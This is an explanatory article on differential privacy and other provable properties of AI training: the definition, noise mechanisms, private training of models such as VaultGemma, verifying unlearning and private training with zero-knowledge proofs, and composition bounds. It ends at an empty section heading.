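# Differential privacy as a model for other provable properties of AI systems

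## What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of an algorithm. Organisations that hold sensitive records, such as census bureaus, hospitals and phone makers, use it to publish statistics or train models while hiding each person's contribution. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced the definition under the name ε-indistinguishability. According to *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025), the US Census Bureau was the first to deploy it, for a display of commuting patterns. Google has since used it for Chrome's usage data, Microsoft for Windows telemetry and Apple for counting emoji. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, an official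 manual for checking claims of differential privacy, for the US standards agency NIST. Researchers have also reused the form of the definition for properties other than privacy, including robustness to tampered inputs, the deletion of training data, fairness and copyright.

### Why accurate statistics leak

Removing names and addresses from records before releasing them, the obvious way to protect people, usually leaves enough information to identify them. Latanya Sweeney showed that ZIP code, birth date and sex together singled out 87.1% of respondents to the 1990 US census. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) recounts that Sweeney also mailed the governor of Massachusetts his own health record after he had claimed that a release of anonymous records put nobody's privacy at risk.

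Publishing only totals can still expose individuals, because anyone can subtract one total from another. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of a Mr. X who is known to be in a medical database. One query counts the people with the sickle cell trait, and another counts the people with the trait who are not named X. Both queries cover large groups, but the difference between the answers reveals whether Mr. X has the trait. The data holder, usually called the curator, could try to detect such pairs of queries and refuse to answer them. But a refusal can itself reveal information, and if the query language is rich enough, there may be no algorithm that decides which pairs are attacks.

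Adding a little noise to each answer does not protect people's data for long if the questions keep coming. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied a database with one secret bit per person and queries that count the ones in any chosen subset. According to Dwork and colleagues' account of the result, if the errors are much smaller than √n for n people, an adversary with ordinary computing power can rebuild the database almost exactly, with perhaps 0.01% of entries wrong. A related problem arose in genetics. Given someone's DNA, published allele frequencies from a disease study can in theory reveal whether that person was among the patients, and the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by closing public access to such figures. Any protection therefore requires some error, but the field lacked a way to state how much protection a given amount of error provides.

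### The definition

A mechanism is a randomized algorithm that takes a dataset and produces an output: a count, a table, the weights of a trained model. Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one person's record. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

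S is any event an observer might care about, such as "the published count is above 500" or "the model completes this phone number". Because x and x′ are interchangeable, the bound holds in both directions, so one record cannot make any event much more or less likely. Two output distributions that satisfy the bound in both directions are called (ε, δ)-indistinguishable.

Definitions of "neighbouring" datasets differ slightly. Dwork and colleagues change the value of one record, while *Intro to Differential Privacy, Properties, Randomized Response* (Ligett, 2016) adds or removes a record. This choice mostly changes constants. What counts as one record matters far more, because the stated ε applies to that unit, whether it is a person's whole history, a single hospital visit or a passage of text.

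The parameter ε (epsilon), also called the privacy budget, caps the ratio between the two probabilities. If ε and δ were both zero, the output would not depend on anyone's data and would be useless. With larger values of ε, an observer who knows every record but one can learn something about the last. If the observer is weighing two possibilities for that record and δ is zero, Bayes' rule implies that the output can change the odds between them by a factor of at most e^ε.

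| ε | Largest ratio, e^ε | Highest certainty an observer can reach from an even guess (δ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.1 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

Theorists often advise an ε of about 1, according to OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys*, a page from an open-source privacy project.

The second parameter, δ (delta), allows for rare failures, and it is useful only when it is far smaller than one over the number of records. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a mechanism that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record. Changing one record moves the output distribution by only 1/n, so the mechanism satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it exposes somebody every time it runs.

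All the probabilities come from the mechanism's random choices. The data are fixed and arbitrary, so the guarantee holds whatever the population looks like and whatever else an attacker knows. A deterministic algorithm cannot qualify unless it gives the same output for every dataset. If two datasets give different outputs, changing the first into the second one record at a time must change the output at some step. At that step, changing a single record lowers the probability of the previous output from 1 to 0, which the definition does not allow.

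### Randomized response

The simplest private mechanism, randomized response, is older than the definition of differential privacy. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing questions. In the version that Ligett takes from Dwork and Roth, each respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads or "no" for tails.

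Someone whose true answer is yes therefore reports "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, while someone whose true answer is no does so with probability 1/4. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, as do the probabilities of reporting "no", so the mechanism is differentially private with ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0. If a tenth of the population did the embarrassing thing, a reported "yes" raises the chance that the respondent did it from 10% to 25%, and the respondent can always say that the coins produced the answer.

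The surveyor can still estimate the total. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people did it. The expected number of "yes" reports is 3/4 × 300 + 1/4 × 700 = 400. Subtracting the 250 that the second coin produces and doubling the rest gives 300, with a standard error of about 27 people.

The same ε can feel quite different when there are more possible answers. Cyffers extends the scheme to 3,790 emoji. At ε = ln 3, the reported emoji is wrong 99.92% of the time. A 75% chance of the truth requires an ε of about 9.3, which most people in the field would call very high. Cyffers concludes that intuitions from the yes-or-no case tend to overstate the danger. That is fair for an observer who starts with no idea of the answer. But an observer who has already narrowed the choice to two emoji, whom the definition also covers, learns nearly everything at ε = 9.3.

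### Sensitivity, and how much noise to add

Randomized response protects people even from the surveyor, at a heavy cost in accuracy. If respondents trust a curator with their true answers, the curator can add noise once, to the total. The amount depends on how far one record can move the answer, which Dwork and colleagues named the sensitivity of the function f:

S(f) = max ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ over all neighbouring x and x′

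Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in the answer's coordinates. A count has sensitivity 1. A histogram has sensitivity 2 however many bins it has, because a changed record can leave one bin and enter another. A sum of incomes has no finite sensitivity unless the curator caps the incomes. The maximum is taken over all possible datasets, so no one can learn anything about the curator's dataset from the size of the noise.

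The Laplace mechanism publishes f(x) plus a random number from the Laplace distribution, whose density at y is proportional to exp(−|y|/λ), with the scale λ set to S(f)/ε. This satisfies ε-differential privacy because replacing x by x′ shifts the centre of the distribution by at most S(f), which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(S(f)/λ) = e^ε. If the answer has several coordinates, each gets independent noise of the same scale, and the same argument applies.

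In the survey above, at the same ε of ln 3, the Laplace noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3 people, compared with 27 for randomized response. The Laplace noise also does not grow with the dataset. The same amount hides Mr. X equally well among 500 patients or in a register of 50 million, where an error of one or two people would be negligible.

Gaussian noise usually works better than Laplace noise for answers with very many coordinates. The Gaussian mechanism measures sensitivity by Euclidean length, Δ₂, and adds normal noise with variance 2 ln(1.25/δ) · Δ₂²/ε² to each coordinate. This formula holds for ε below 1 and requires δ above zero. The improvement comes from using Euclidean length instead of the sum of absolute changes, which sets the scale of Laplace noise. If one record can change each of a million coordinates by 1, the absolute changes add up to a million, but the Euclidean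 length is only a thousand.

### Training a model privately

Training a neural network involves a long series of sums of this kind. At each step, the training program computes a gradient, the direction in which to nudge the model's weights, for every example in a batch, and averages them. Nothing limits the size of one example's gradient, so the sum has no finite sensitivity. Private gradient descent (DP-SGD) therefore clips the gradients, shrinking any that are longer than a set length C to length C, so that one example can add at most C to the sum. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, divides by the batch size and takes the step. The noise multiplier σ sets the size of the noise relative to C. A program called a privacy accountant bounds the total privacy loss over all the steps.

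VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that Google released in September 2025, is the best-known model trained this way from the start. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives its guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. Training took 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, with a noise multiplier of 0.61. VaultGemma is much less capable than its non-private counterpart, Gemma 3 1B. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, it scored 11.2%, against 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B and 6.0% for GPT-2, a model from 2019.

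*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) used the privately pretrained VaultGemma to study whether private training makes models produce more false statements, and found that it does. The paper also reports fine-tuning an older model, GPT-J 6B, on Wikipedia articles absent from its training data. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the claims it generated about AI topics were correct. The share was 37.7% after fine-tuning without privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 did not measurably improve accuracy.

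Smaller private models are already in daily use. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google now trains models for its Gboard phone keyboard inside secure hardware that keeps the raw data from the operator. The training program is in a public log, so outsiders can check how it establishes the privacy guarantee.

### What the promise leaves out

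Dwork and Roth illustrate the limit of the promise with a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a certain man smokes then raises his premiums. The study has harmed him, or perhaps helped him if the news makes him quit. But the insurer would have learned the same thing and raised his premiums even if he had stayed out of the study, so this is not a breach of differential privacy. Dwork (2011) makes the same point about a smoker called Mary, attributing the harm to the finding rather than to her participation.

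Differential privacy compares the real output of an analysis with a counterfactual baseline that counts as harmless, the output of the same analysis without a given person's record. Ligett considers a stronger promise, that the output should let nobody learn anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. No useful study could keep that promise, since anyone who learns that smoking is linked to cancer learns something about every smoker.

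The promise also does not cover information that many records share. In Google's announcement of the model, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model has essentially not learned a fact that appears in a single training sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. This is desirable for medical knowledge but not for a private phone number that appears on twenty websites. When δ is zero, changing k records at once weakens the bound from ε to kε. At ε = 2, five copies of a text allow a probability ratio of e^10, or about 22,000, which gives little protection.

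Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues sampled about a million of VaultGemma's training passages and detected no memorization. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, VaultGemma produced the next 50 exactly in 7.6% of cases. Two ordinary models, one of the same size and one with the same training recipe, did so in 10.7% and 10.9% of cases. These results don't contradict the guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time, but they would surprise a reader who took "private" to mean "will not repeat my data".

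### Seven features of the definition

Anyone who wants a definition of the same kind for another property can check it against seven features of this one:

1. It describes an algorithm: the guarantee belongs to the mechanism, and no single output can have it or lack it.
2. It names a baseline, the same analysis without one person's record.
3. It holds in the worst case, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every attacker.
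4. It has a graded parameter, ε, so that people can trade protection against accuracy.
5. It composes: when several private mechanisms use the same data, there is a bound on their total loss.
6. It survives post-processing: further computation on the output cannot weaken the guarantee without touching the data again.
7. Outsiders can audit it, by attacking a mechanism to obtain a statistical lower bound on its true ε.

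## Guarantees about algorithms and guarantees about trained models

Two training programs can produce the same weights even though only one is private. Suppose the file w holds the weights of a medical model. One program outputs w whatever dataset it receives, so it satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0. Another outputs w if Alice's record is in the dataset and a file of zeros if it is not. Anyone who knows how the second program works and sees w learns for certain that Alice is in the data, so that program doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. Someone who receives only w can't tell which program produced it, and so can't determine ε, which depends on what the program would have output for other datasets.

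The same thing can happen with ordinary training. Suppose a company runs private gradient descent a hundred times with fresh noise and publishes the model that fits its data best. A single run could have produced the same weights, but the choice among the hundred models also depended on the data, and the ε calculated for one run does not cover that choice.

### k-anonymity and the two hospitals

An older approach, k-anonymity, puts the condition on the released data. Latanya Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati proposed it in the late 1990s. It requires every row of a published table to share its identifying details, such as age and postcode, with at least k − 1 other rows. Curators usually do this by making the details less precise, so that an age of 28 becomes 20–29. Anyone who has the table can check the condition by counting rows.

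Suppose two hospitals each publish a table that contains these rows:

| Hospital | Age | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20–29 | 130xx | Asthma |
| A | 20–29 | 130xx | Diabetes |
| A | 20–29 | 130xx | Epilepsy |
| B | 25–34 | 130xx | Epilepsy |
| B | 25–34 | 130xx | Hepatitis |
| B | 25–34 | 130xx | Migraine |

Both groups satisfy the condition with k = 3. A neighbour knows that Alice is 28, lives in postcode 13012 and went to both hospitals about the same illness. Each table leaves three possible diagnoses, but only epilepsy appears in both, so the neighbour learns her diagnosis and which row is hers in each table.

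Both hospitals satisfied k-anonymity, but it applies to one table at a time, so it can't limit what two tables reveal together. It also doesn't limit how the curator chooses the table. Hospital A could use the age band 20–29 if Alice has epilepsy and 18–29 if she doesn't, and both versions would satisfy k-anonymity. Differential privacy rules this out because it restricts the procedure that chooses the table. It also bounds the total privacy loss when both hospitals publish.

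### Forging a training log

Deleting someone's data from a trained model raises a similar problem. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people withdraw their data, and a company may then have to remove the data's influence from a model, which researchers call machine unlearning. Retraining without the data works but takes a lot of computation. Other methods use less by adjusting the weights directly, and their designers often judge success by how close the result is to a retrained model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that this test is unsound because the original weights may already pass it.

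Their argument uses a training log. At each step the trainer saves a checkpoint of the weights and notes the minibatch, the small group of examples that produced the next update. A verifier can repeat any step from its checkpoint and see whether the result lands close enough to the next one. The verifier normally has to allow some error, since different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. Researchers designed these logs to expose people who steal a finished model, because a thief would struggle to invent a whole training history. A company that wants to fake a deletion already has a genuine history and only needs to change a few entries:

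1. It finds every step whose minibatch contains the record.
2. It draws other examples from the dataset and groups them at random into many candidate minibatches.
3. It computes the update from each candidate and picks the one that lands closest to the next checkpoint.
4. It writes that minibatch into the log in place of the original and leaves the checkpoints alone.

The weights are unchanged, but the log now describes a training run that never used the record. If the verifier accepts this log, the model counts as both trained and not trained on that person's data.

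Large minibatches make this easier because each update is an average. If the update from one random example has total variance σ², the average over b examples has variance σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average lies at least a distance t from its mean with probability at most σ²/(bt²). Two independent minibatches therefore give updates within 2t of each other with probability at least (1 − σ²/(bt²))², which approaches 1 as b grows. Thudi and colleagues extend the argument to whole logs and prove that, for any tolerance above zero, some datasets with no example in common can account for the same log.

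They also tested the forgery on LeNet-5, a small image classifier, using the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. With minibatches of 1,000 images, the forged updates differed from the recorded checkpoints by about 10⁻⁶. When they drew the substitutes from only 1,000 of the images, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms. A company can try to show that it ran a proper deletion procedure, but neither the weights nor a log of this kind is enough to show this.

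### How good the forgeries are

Teodora Baluta and colleagues replied with *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), which gives conditions that a verifier can check efficiently at a checkpoint to rule out forgery at that step. Every checkpoint sampled in the experiments met these conditions. Baluta presented the test as a way to settle lawsuits over whether a company trained on an artist's work.

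The proof applies to exact forgery, where the substitute gives the same update. Baluta and colleagues argue that a verifier should require an exact match, since training is deterministic once the random seeds, software and hardware are fixed. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, object that the original hardware is often unavailable. They compared the error from honest reruns with the error from known forging attacks.

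For LeNet on MNIST, rerunning a step on the same graphics card gave errors of about 10⁻⁸, and switching to a different card gave about 10⁻⁷. In most settings, forgeries that replaced a whole minibatch had errors at least 10,000 times as large as the largest error from an honest rerun. The ratio fell to about 100 with bfloat16, a low-precision number format that speeds up training.

Replacing one example in a large minibatch is easier because the other examples can stay in it. In these tests the forging error ranged from about the honest level, in some bfloat16 runs, to nearly 100,000 times that level. The error was small when the model had already learned the example well, because such an example barely affects the update and another well-learned example can replace it. But a record normally comes up once in every pass through the data, so the forger also has to replace it in the early passes,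 when its effect is large.

Suliman and colleagues conclude that a well-informed verifier would catch the existing attacks. But it is hard to choose how much error the verifier should tolerate. Even with deterministic settings, an honest log from one type of card was off by about 10⁻⁶ on another. A verifier who had set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ after testing on a single card would reject that log, but raising the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ would allow errors about as large as those in Thudi and colleagues' best forgeries.

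Better attacks might exist, but exact substitutes for a data point seem to be rare. Suliman and colleagues show that finding one for a fully connected network amounts to solving a system of linear equations. The system may have infinitely many solutions, but few will be valid images with valid labels, and they conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that in linear regression, the exact substitutes for a data point form a set of measure zero if the point's gradient isn't zero. A point drawn at random from a continuous distribution would therefore almost never work. However, two people may contribute identical records to a real dataset, and each record is then an exact substitute for the other.

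The reply seriously weakens the claim that a company could easily rewrite its log undetected. It doesn't show that tests of the final weights alone can work, because the verifier needs the checkpoints and the training data, and someone who downloads a model has neither. Even an unforgeable log would not establish ε, because it would document only one run and the noise used in it. The verifier would still need to know that the trainer had sampled the noise at random rather than choosing it.

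### Three things a guarantee can describe

In machine learning, differential privacy is usually a property of the training algorithm. Other guarantees apply to a prediction procedure that uses a fixed model. In randomized smoothing, for example, the user runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. The user can then prove that small changes to the input would not change that answer.

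A guarantee can also describe the fixed model itself. For example, a tiny network might compute 2 · max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 1 for inputs between 0 and 1. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so max(0, x₁ − x₂) lies between 0 and 1, and the output lies between 1 and 3. These bounds hold for every permitted input, including untested ones. Programs called neural network verifiers can compute such bounds layer by layer for larger networks, although simple bounds tend to become looser with more layers.

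| What the guarantee describes | Example | What a user who has only the model can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | Private gradient descent | Not the value of ε, which depends on how the training ran |
| Prediction procedure round a fixed model | Randomized smoothing | The guarantee for each prediction, by running the procedure; it doesn't cover direct use of the model |
| Fixed model | Bounds on the output over a set of inputs | The bounds, by running a verifier on the weights; a change to the weights requires a new check |

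A training guarantee is the hardest of these to check, but it covers attacks that the others do not. If the stated ε is correct, it limits what any attack on the weights can reveal about one record, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Even a tight output bound does not limit what attacks on the weights can reveal. The extraction tests on VaultGemma examined one fixed model, so they could not determine the ε of the training algorithm.

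### Proving that the promised algorithm ran

An outsider cannot establish any privacy guarantee by sending test datasets to a company's training system and studying the models it returns, as Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, a dishonest company could build a system that leaks the dataset to anyone with a secret key, and no feasible amount of testing without the key would distinguish it from a private system.

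The company can instead prove that it followed the agreed program. Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic protocol that convinces an auditor that a computation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. The protocol works as follows:

1. The company announces its ε and δ and agrees the training program with the auditor, including the clipping length, the noise multiplier and the number of steps.
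2. The company commits to its dataset. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the auditor can't see inside, and the company can't change the contents later.
3. The company commits to a random number k, and the auditor then sends another, r. Combining the two bit by bit gives the seed for all the randomness in training. The company can't steer the seed because it fixed k before seeing r. The auditor can't work out the seed without k, and so can't subtract the noise.
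4. The company proves that it chose the minibatches, clipped the gradients, added the noise and updated the weights as agreed.
5. The auditor checks the claimed ε from the agreed settings, using a public accounting method.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the system took about 100 hours to certify a model with 91% accuracy at ε = 0.55 and δ = 10⁻⁵. It took 4 hours to certify a model with 80% accuracy at ε = 0.18. These guarantees are strong, but each model was only a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, applied to features from a network that others had trained on public images. The longest run had 225 steps, a tiny fraction of the number in VaultGemma's training.

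The certificate also depends on things outside the proof. Shamsabadi and colleagues take the accounting method as given, and they shuffle the data in a way that doesn't quite match its assumptions, although they say a fix would add little overhead. The proof also doesn't cover what the company did to the data before committing to it. If a hospital had copied one patient's details into ten rows, the proof would still pass verification, but the patient's protection could be ten times weaker, as measured by ε.

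Later systems make the proofs easier to check. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) proves each training step separately and folds the proofs into a single 3–4 kilobyte proof. Anyone can check it in 2–5 milliseconds, however long the training was. The company's work still grows with the amount of data, and the largest network in the experiments had about 11 million parameters.

VeriDP also needs no live auditor, because it derives the seed from the company's own number k and a hash of its commitment to k. A company that can compute the seed by itself could try many values of k in private and publish the run it liked best, although Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe the resulting seed as unbiased. A trusted public source of random numbers, which Bell and colleagues suggest for their own protocol, would be safer if it released the numbers after the company had committed to its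 data and to k.

Bell and colleagues also reduce the computation needed for the proof, for convex problems such as logistic regression. Their algorithm solves a series of such problems and adds noise to each solution. Each problem includes a penalty for moving far from the previous solution, which gives it a single best answer that one record can shift only slightly. If the gradient at the company's proposed solution is nearly zero, the solution must be close to that best answer, however the company found it. The verifier can therefore skip the search and check only the proposed solution and the noise. At the scale of MNIST, this took 3 hours on a laptop. The method relies on convexity, which neural networks lack. Secure hardware like the kind Google uses for its keyboard models can handle larger networks, but outsiders then have to trust the hardware.

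Similar proofs can cover deletion. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel et al., 2022) requires a company to prove that it trained on a particular dataset, that it ran the agreed deletion procedure and that the deleted record is not in the new dataset. The proofs must also cover every later update, since the company could otherwise put the record back. The proofs don't stop the company from adding the same data again under a new identifier.

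A proof of correct computation doesn't by itself rule out forging either, because a company that has found a good substitute minibatch can really carry out the computation on it, as Thudi and colleagues point out. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defences against two known ways of finding substitutes, random sampling and swapping in the most similar example of the same class. Thudi and colleagues suggest that a general solution would also need restrictions on where the training data came from.

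## Composition and post-processing

Once a company has established the ε of a training run, other people will use the model in ways the company did not foresee, and the company will probably use the same data again. Post-processing invariance means that the same ε holds whatever anyone does with the model, provided they don't use the data again. If the company does analyze the data again, composition gives a bound on the total privacy loss.

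### Post-processing

Suppose a mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private and an analyst applies a function f to its output. Take any set T of final results, and let S be the set of outputs of M that f turns into a result in T. Then f(M(x)) is in T exactly when M(x) is in S, so for neighbouring datasets x and x′

Pr[f(M(x)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ = e^ε · Pr[f(M(x′)) ∈ T] + δ

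If f flips coins of its own, the argument holds for every outcome of the coins and therefore on average.

The proof assumes only that f does not use the protected data again. It holds even if the analyst has unlimited computing power. Fine-tuning a private model on public text, compressing it or attacking it are functions of the output, so none of them can raise ε. Cyffers contrasts this with privacy scores based on known attacks, which may not stay valid as attacks improve. The curator can also process the output, for example by changing a noisy patient count of −3 to 0, without weakening the privacy guarantee.

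Some plausible definitions lack this property. Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2026), in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, study analysts who weaken the privacy bound until their results are accurate enough, and prove that one definition proposed for this setting fails. When the bound is fixed, that definition requires the probability ratio to stay within e^ε, except on outputs with a total probability of at most δ. A small example with e^ε = 2 and δ = 0.01 shows the problem:

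| Output | Probability on x | Probability on x′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0 | Infinite |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 |
| C | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Only A exceeds the ratio limit of 2, and its probability is 0.01, so the mechanism passes. But an analyst can merge A and B into a single result, which has probabilities 0.61 and 0.30 on the two datasets. The ratio is then above 2 in 61% of runs, so the mechanism fails, even though merging the results does not use the data. Both versions satisfy standard differential privacy, which adds δ (here 0.01) to the bound for every event. The merged result meets that bound exactly, since 0.61 = 2 × 0.30 + 0.01.

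### Adding up the losses

Noise can hide Mr. X in a single count of people with the sickle cell trait, but every further count may leak a little more about him.

Under basic composition, the ε values of mechanisms that use the same data add up. Suppose k mechanisms use independent noise, and the i-th is εᵢ-differentially private with δ = 0. The probability that they produce the outputs y₁, …, yₖ is the product of their separate probabilities. Replacing x by x′ multiplies the i-th probability by at most e^εᵢ, so it multiplies the product by at most e^(ε₁ + … + εₖ). The combination is therefore differentially private with ε = ε₁ + … + εₖ. For example, twelve monthly counts, each released with ε = 0.1, have a combined ε of at most 1.2.

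The composition bound holds even if the organisations that run the mechanisms do not coordinate or know about each other. Two hospitals that publish k-anonymous tables can jointly reveal a patient's diagnosis, but if each instead publishes differentially private statistics at ε = 0.5, the patient's total privacy loss is at most 1.

When δ has to be zero, no general rule can do better than adding the ε values. Steinke (2022) shows this in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* with k counts that all rise by 1 when one person's record changes, each with its own Laplace noise. If every noisy count lands above both of the possible true values, each is e^ε times as likely under the higher value as under the lower, and the combined ratio is e^(kε). However, this requires all k noise terms to be positive, which has probability 2^−k, or less than one in 10³⁰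 for 100 counts.

### Why losses partly cancel

The privacy loss of an output y is the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities:

L(y) = ln( Pr[M(x) = y] / Pr[M(x′) = y] )

A positive privacy loss is evidence that the dataset is x, and a negative loss is evidence that it is x′. When δ is zero, the loss always lies between −ε and ε. The losses from independent mechanisms add up, and basic composition assumes that each loss takes its largest possible value.

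In randomized response at ε = 0.1, the respondent gives the true answer with probability 52.5%, for a privacy loss of +0.1, and the false answer otherwise, for a loss of −0.1. The average loss is 0.005. Steinke proves that the average is at most ε²/2 for any mechanism with δ = 0. If the respondent answers 100 times, randomizing independently each time, the total loss averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. The total reaches 10 only if all 100 answers are true, which has a probability of about one in 10²⁸.

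Advanced composition uses this cancellation. Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010 that k mechanisms, each (ε, δ)-differentially private, are together (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differentially private for any δ′ above zero, where

ε′ = ε · √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

The first term allows for random variation in the privacy loss, and the second for its average. With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is 5.26 and the second 1.05, for a total of about 6.3, compared with 10 from simple addition. For mechanisms with δ = 0, Steinke derives a tighter version in which the second term is kε²/2, which lowers the total to about 5.8.

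| Mechanisms at ε = 0.1 | Simple addition | Advanced composition, δ′ = 10⁻⁶ | Steinke's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 | 21.6 |

Simple addition gives a better bound for small numbers of mechanisms, here up to about 30 with Steinke's version. With 1,000 mechanisms, the advanced bound is much lower, but an ε of 21.6 is still far too high for a meaningful guarantee. To lower it, the curator would have to add more noise to each answer, but under the advanced bound this noise grows only with √k. To publish 10,000 counts at a total ε of 1, a curator needs Laplace noise of scale 10,000 on each count with simple addition, but only about 535 with advanced composition and δ = 10⁻⁶.

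These formulas still overstate the loss. In one comparison in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015), the advanced bound is about 30–40% above the exact optimum. The privacy accountants that engineers use in training avoid much of this gap by tracking more of the loss distribution than its maximum. This helps especially with Gaussian noise, whose loss distribution has a simple exact form. For 100 counts with Gaussian noise of the same variance as Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 per count, Steinke's formula gives a total ε of about 3.3 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

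### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Analysts usually choose their next question after seeing the last answer. Basic composition still holds in this setting, called adaptive composition. The first answer y₁ determines the second question, but the mechanism is ε₂-private for any question chosen, so the probability of y₂ given y₁ changes by a factor of at most e^ε₂. Advanced composition also holds, because the limits on the size and average of each loss apply whatever the earlier answers were. Private gradient descent depends on adaptive composition because each step computes its gradients at weights that earlier steps produced from the same data.

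An analyst may also want to choose the ε for each question as the work goes on, for example by asking for a more precise answer when a rough one looks interesting. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) describes a rule for this case, called a privacy filter. The curator fixes a total ε at the start and accepts each new question only if the sum of the individual ε values stays within that total. When δ is zero, the proof is again a product of ratios. The sum stays within the total for every possible sequence of answers, so the whole interaction is ε-differentially private.

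### Groups of records

Some secrets, such as a household's income or a text that appears in several documents, involve several records. Two datasets that differ in k records are k single-record changes apart. When δ is zero, each change alters the probability of any event by a factor of at most e^ε, so k changes alter it by a factor of at most e^(kε).

The cancellation behind advanced composition does not help when k people leave a dataset, because a count of them falls by k and a single draw of noise has to hide the whole change. With Laplace noise, the noisy count lands above the true count half the time, and the loss is then the full kε.

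When δ is above zero, it also grows, to δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). For VaultGemma, with ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, this exceeds 1 at k = 13, so the rule guarantees nothing for a text that appears in 13 or more of the model's training sequences.

Group privacy can also protect people whose records affect one another, but it often requires an unacceptable amount of noise. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an infectious disease. One patient may infect relatives, who infect others, so other people's records can reveal the patient's illness. To cover everyone who might be in the chain, the curator may have to treat the whole database as one group, and the noise would then obscure any useful result.

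### Building a large system from small parts

Suppose a hospital sets a total ε of 1 for its patient records. It allocates 0.5 to training a model to predict readmissions, 0.3 to a table of diagnoses and 0.2 to a year of monthly counts. A different engineer can design each part and prove its ε separately, and the hospital only has to check that the three numbers add up to 1. Charts, forecasts and synthetic patients based only on the published results add nothing to the total. To get a more accurate model, the hospital has to reduce the ε of another part or accept a larger total. Steinke points out that this choice is a value judgement, which can't be settled by the theorems.

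A model trained with differential privacy is a large system. Its engineers prove that one step of clipping and adding noise is private, then use adaptive composition to cover thousands of steps. Everyone who later uses the weights relies on post-processing. Räisä and colleagues note that many private algorithms likewise release some intermediate quantity with a simple mechanism and compute the rest from it.

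The same rules apply when a company trains a hundred models with differential privacy and publishes the best one. If the company compares the models on public test data, the choice is post-processing, and the total privacy loss is at most that of releasing all hundred. If it compares them on the private data, the comparison must also be differentially private and uses an additional share of the privacy budget.

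Without composition, engineers would have to analyse each new mechanism together with every other one in the system. Bai and colleagues say the privacy analysis of a complex system then becomes intractable. In *Differential privacy*, Dwork calls the ability to reason about cumulative loss the key to the definition's success. But composition also means a privacy budget eventually runs out. If the hospital publishes from the same records again next year, the new privacy loss adds to this year's total.

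### Four axioms for privacy

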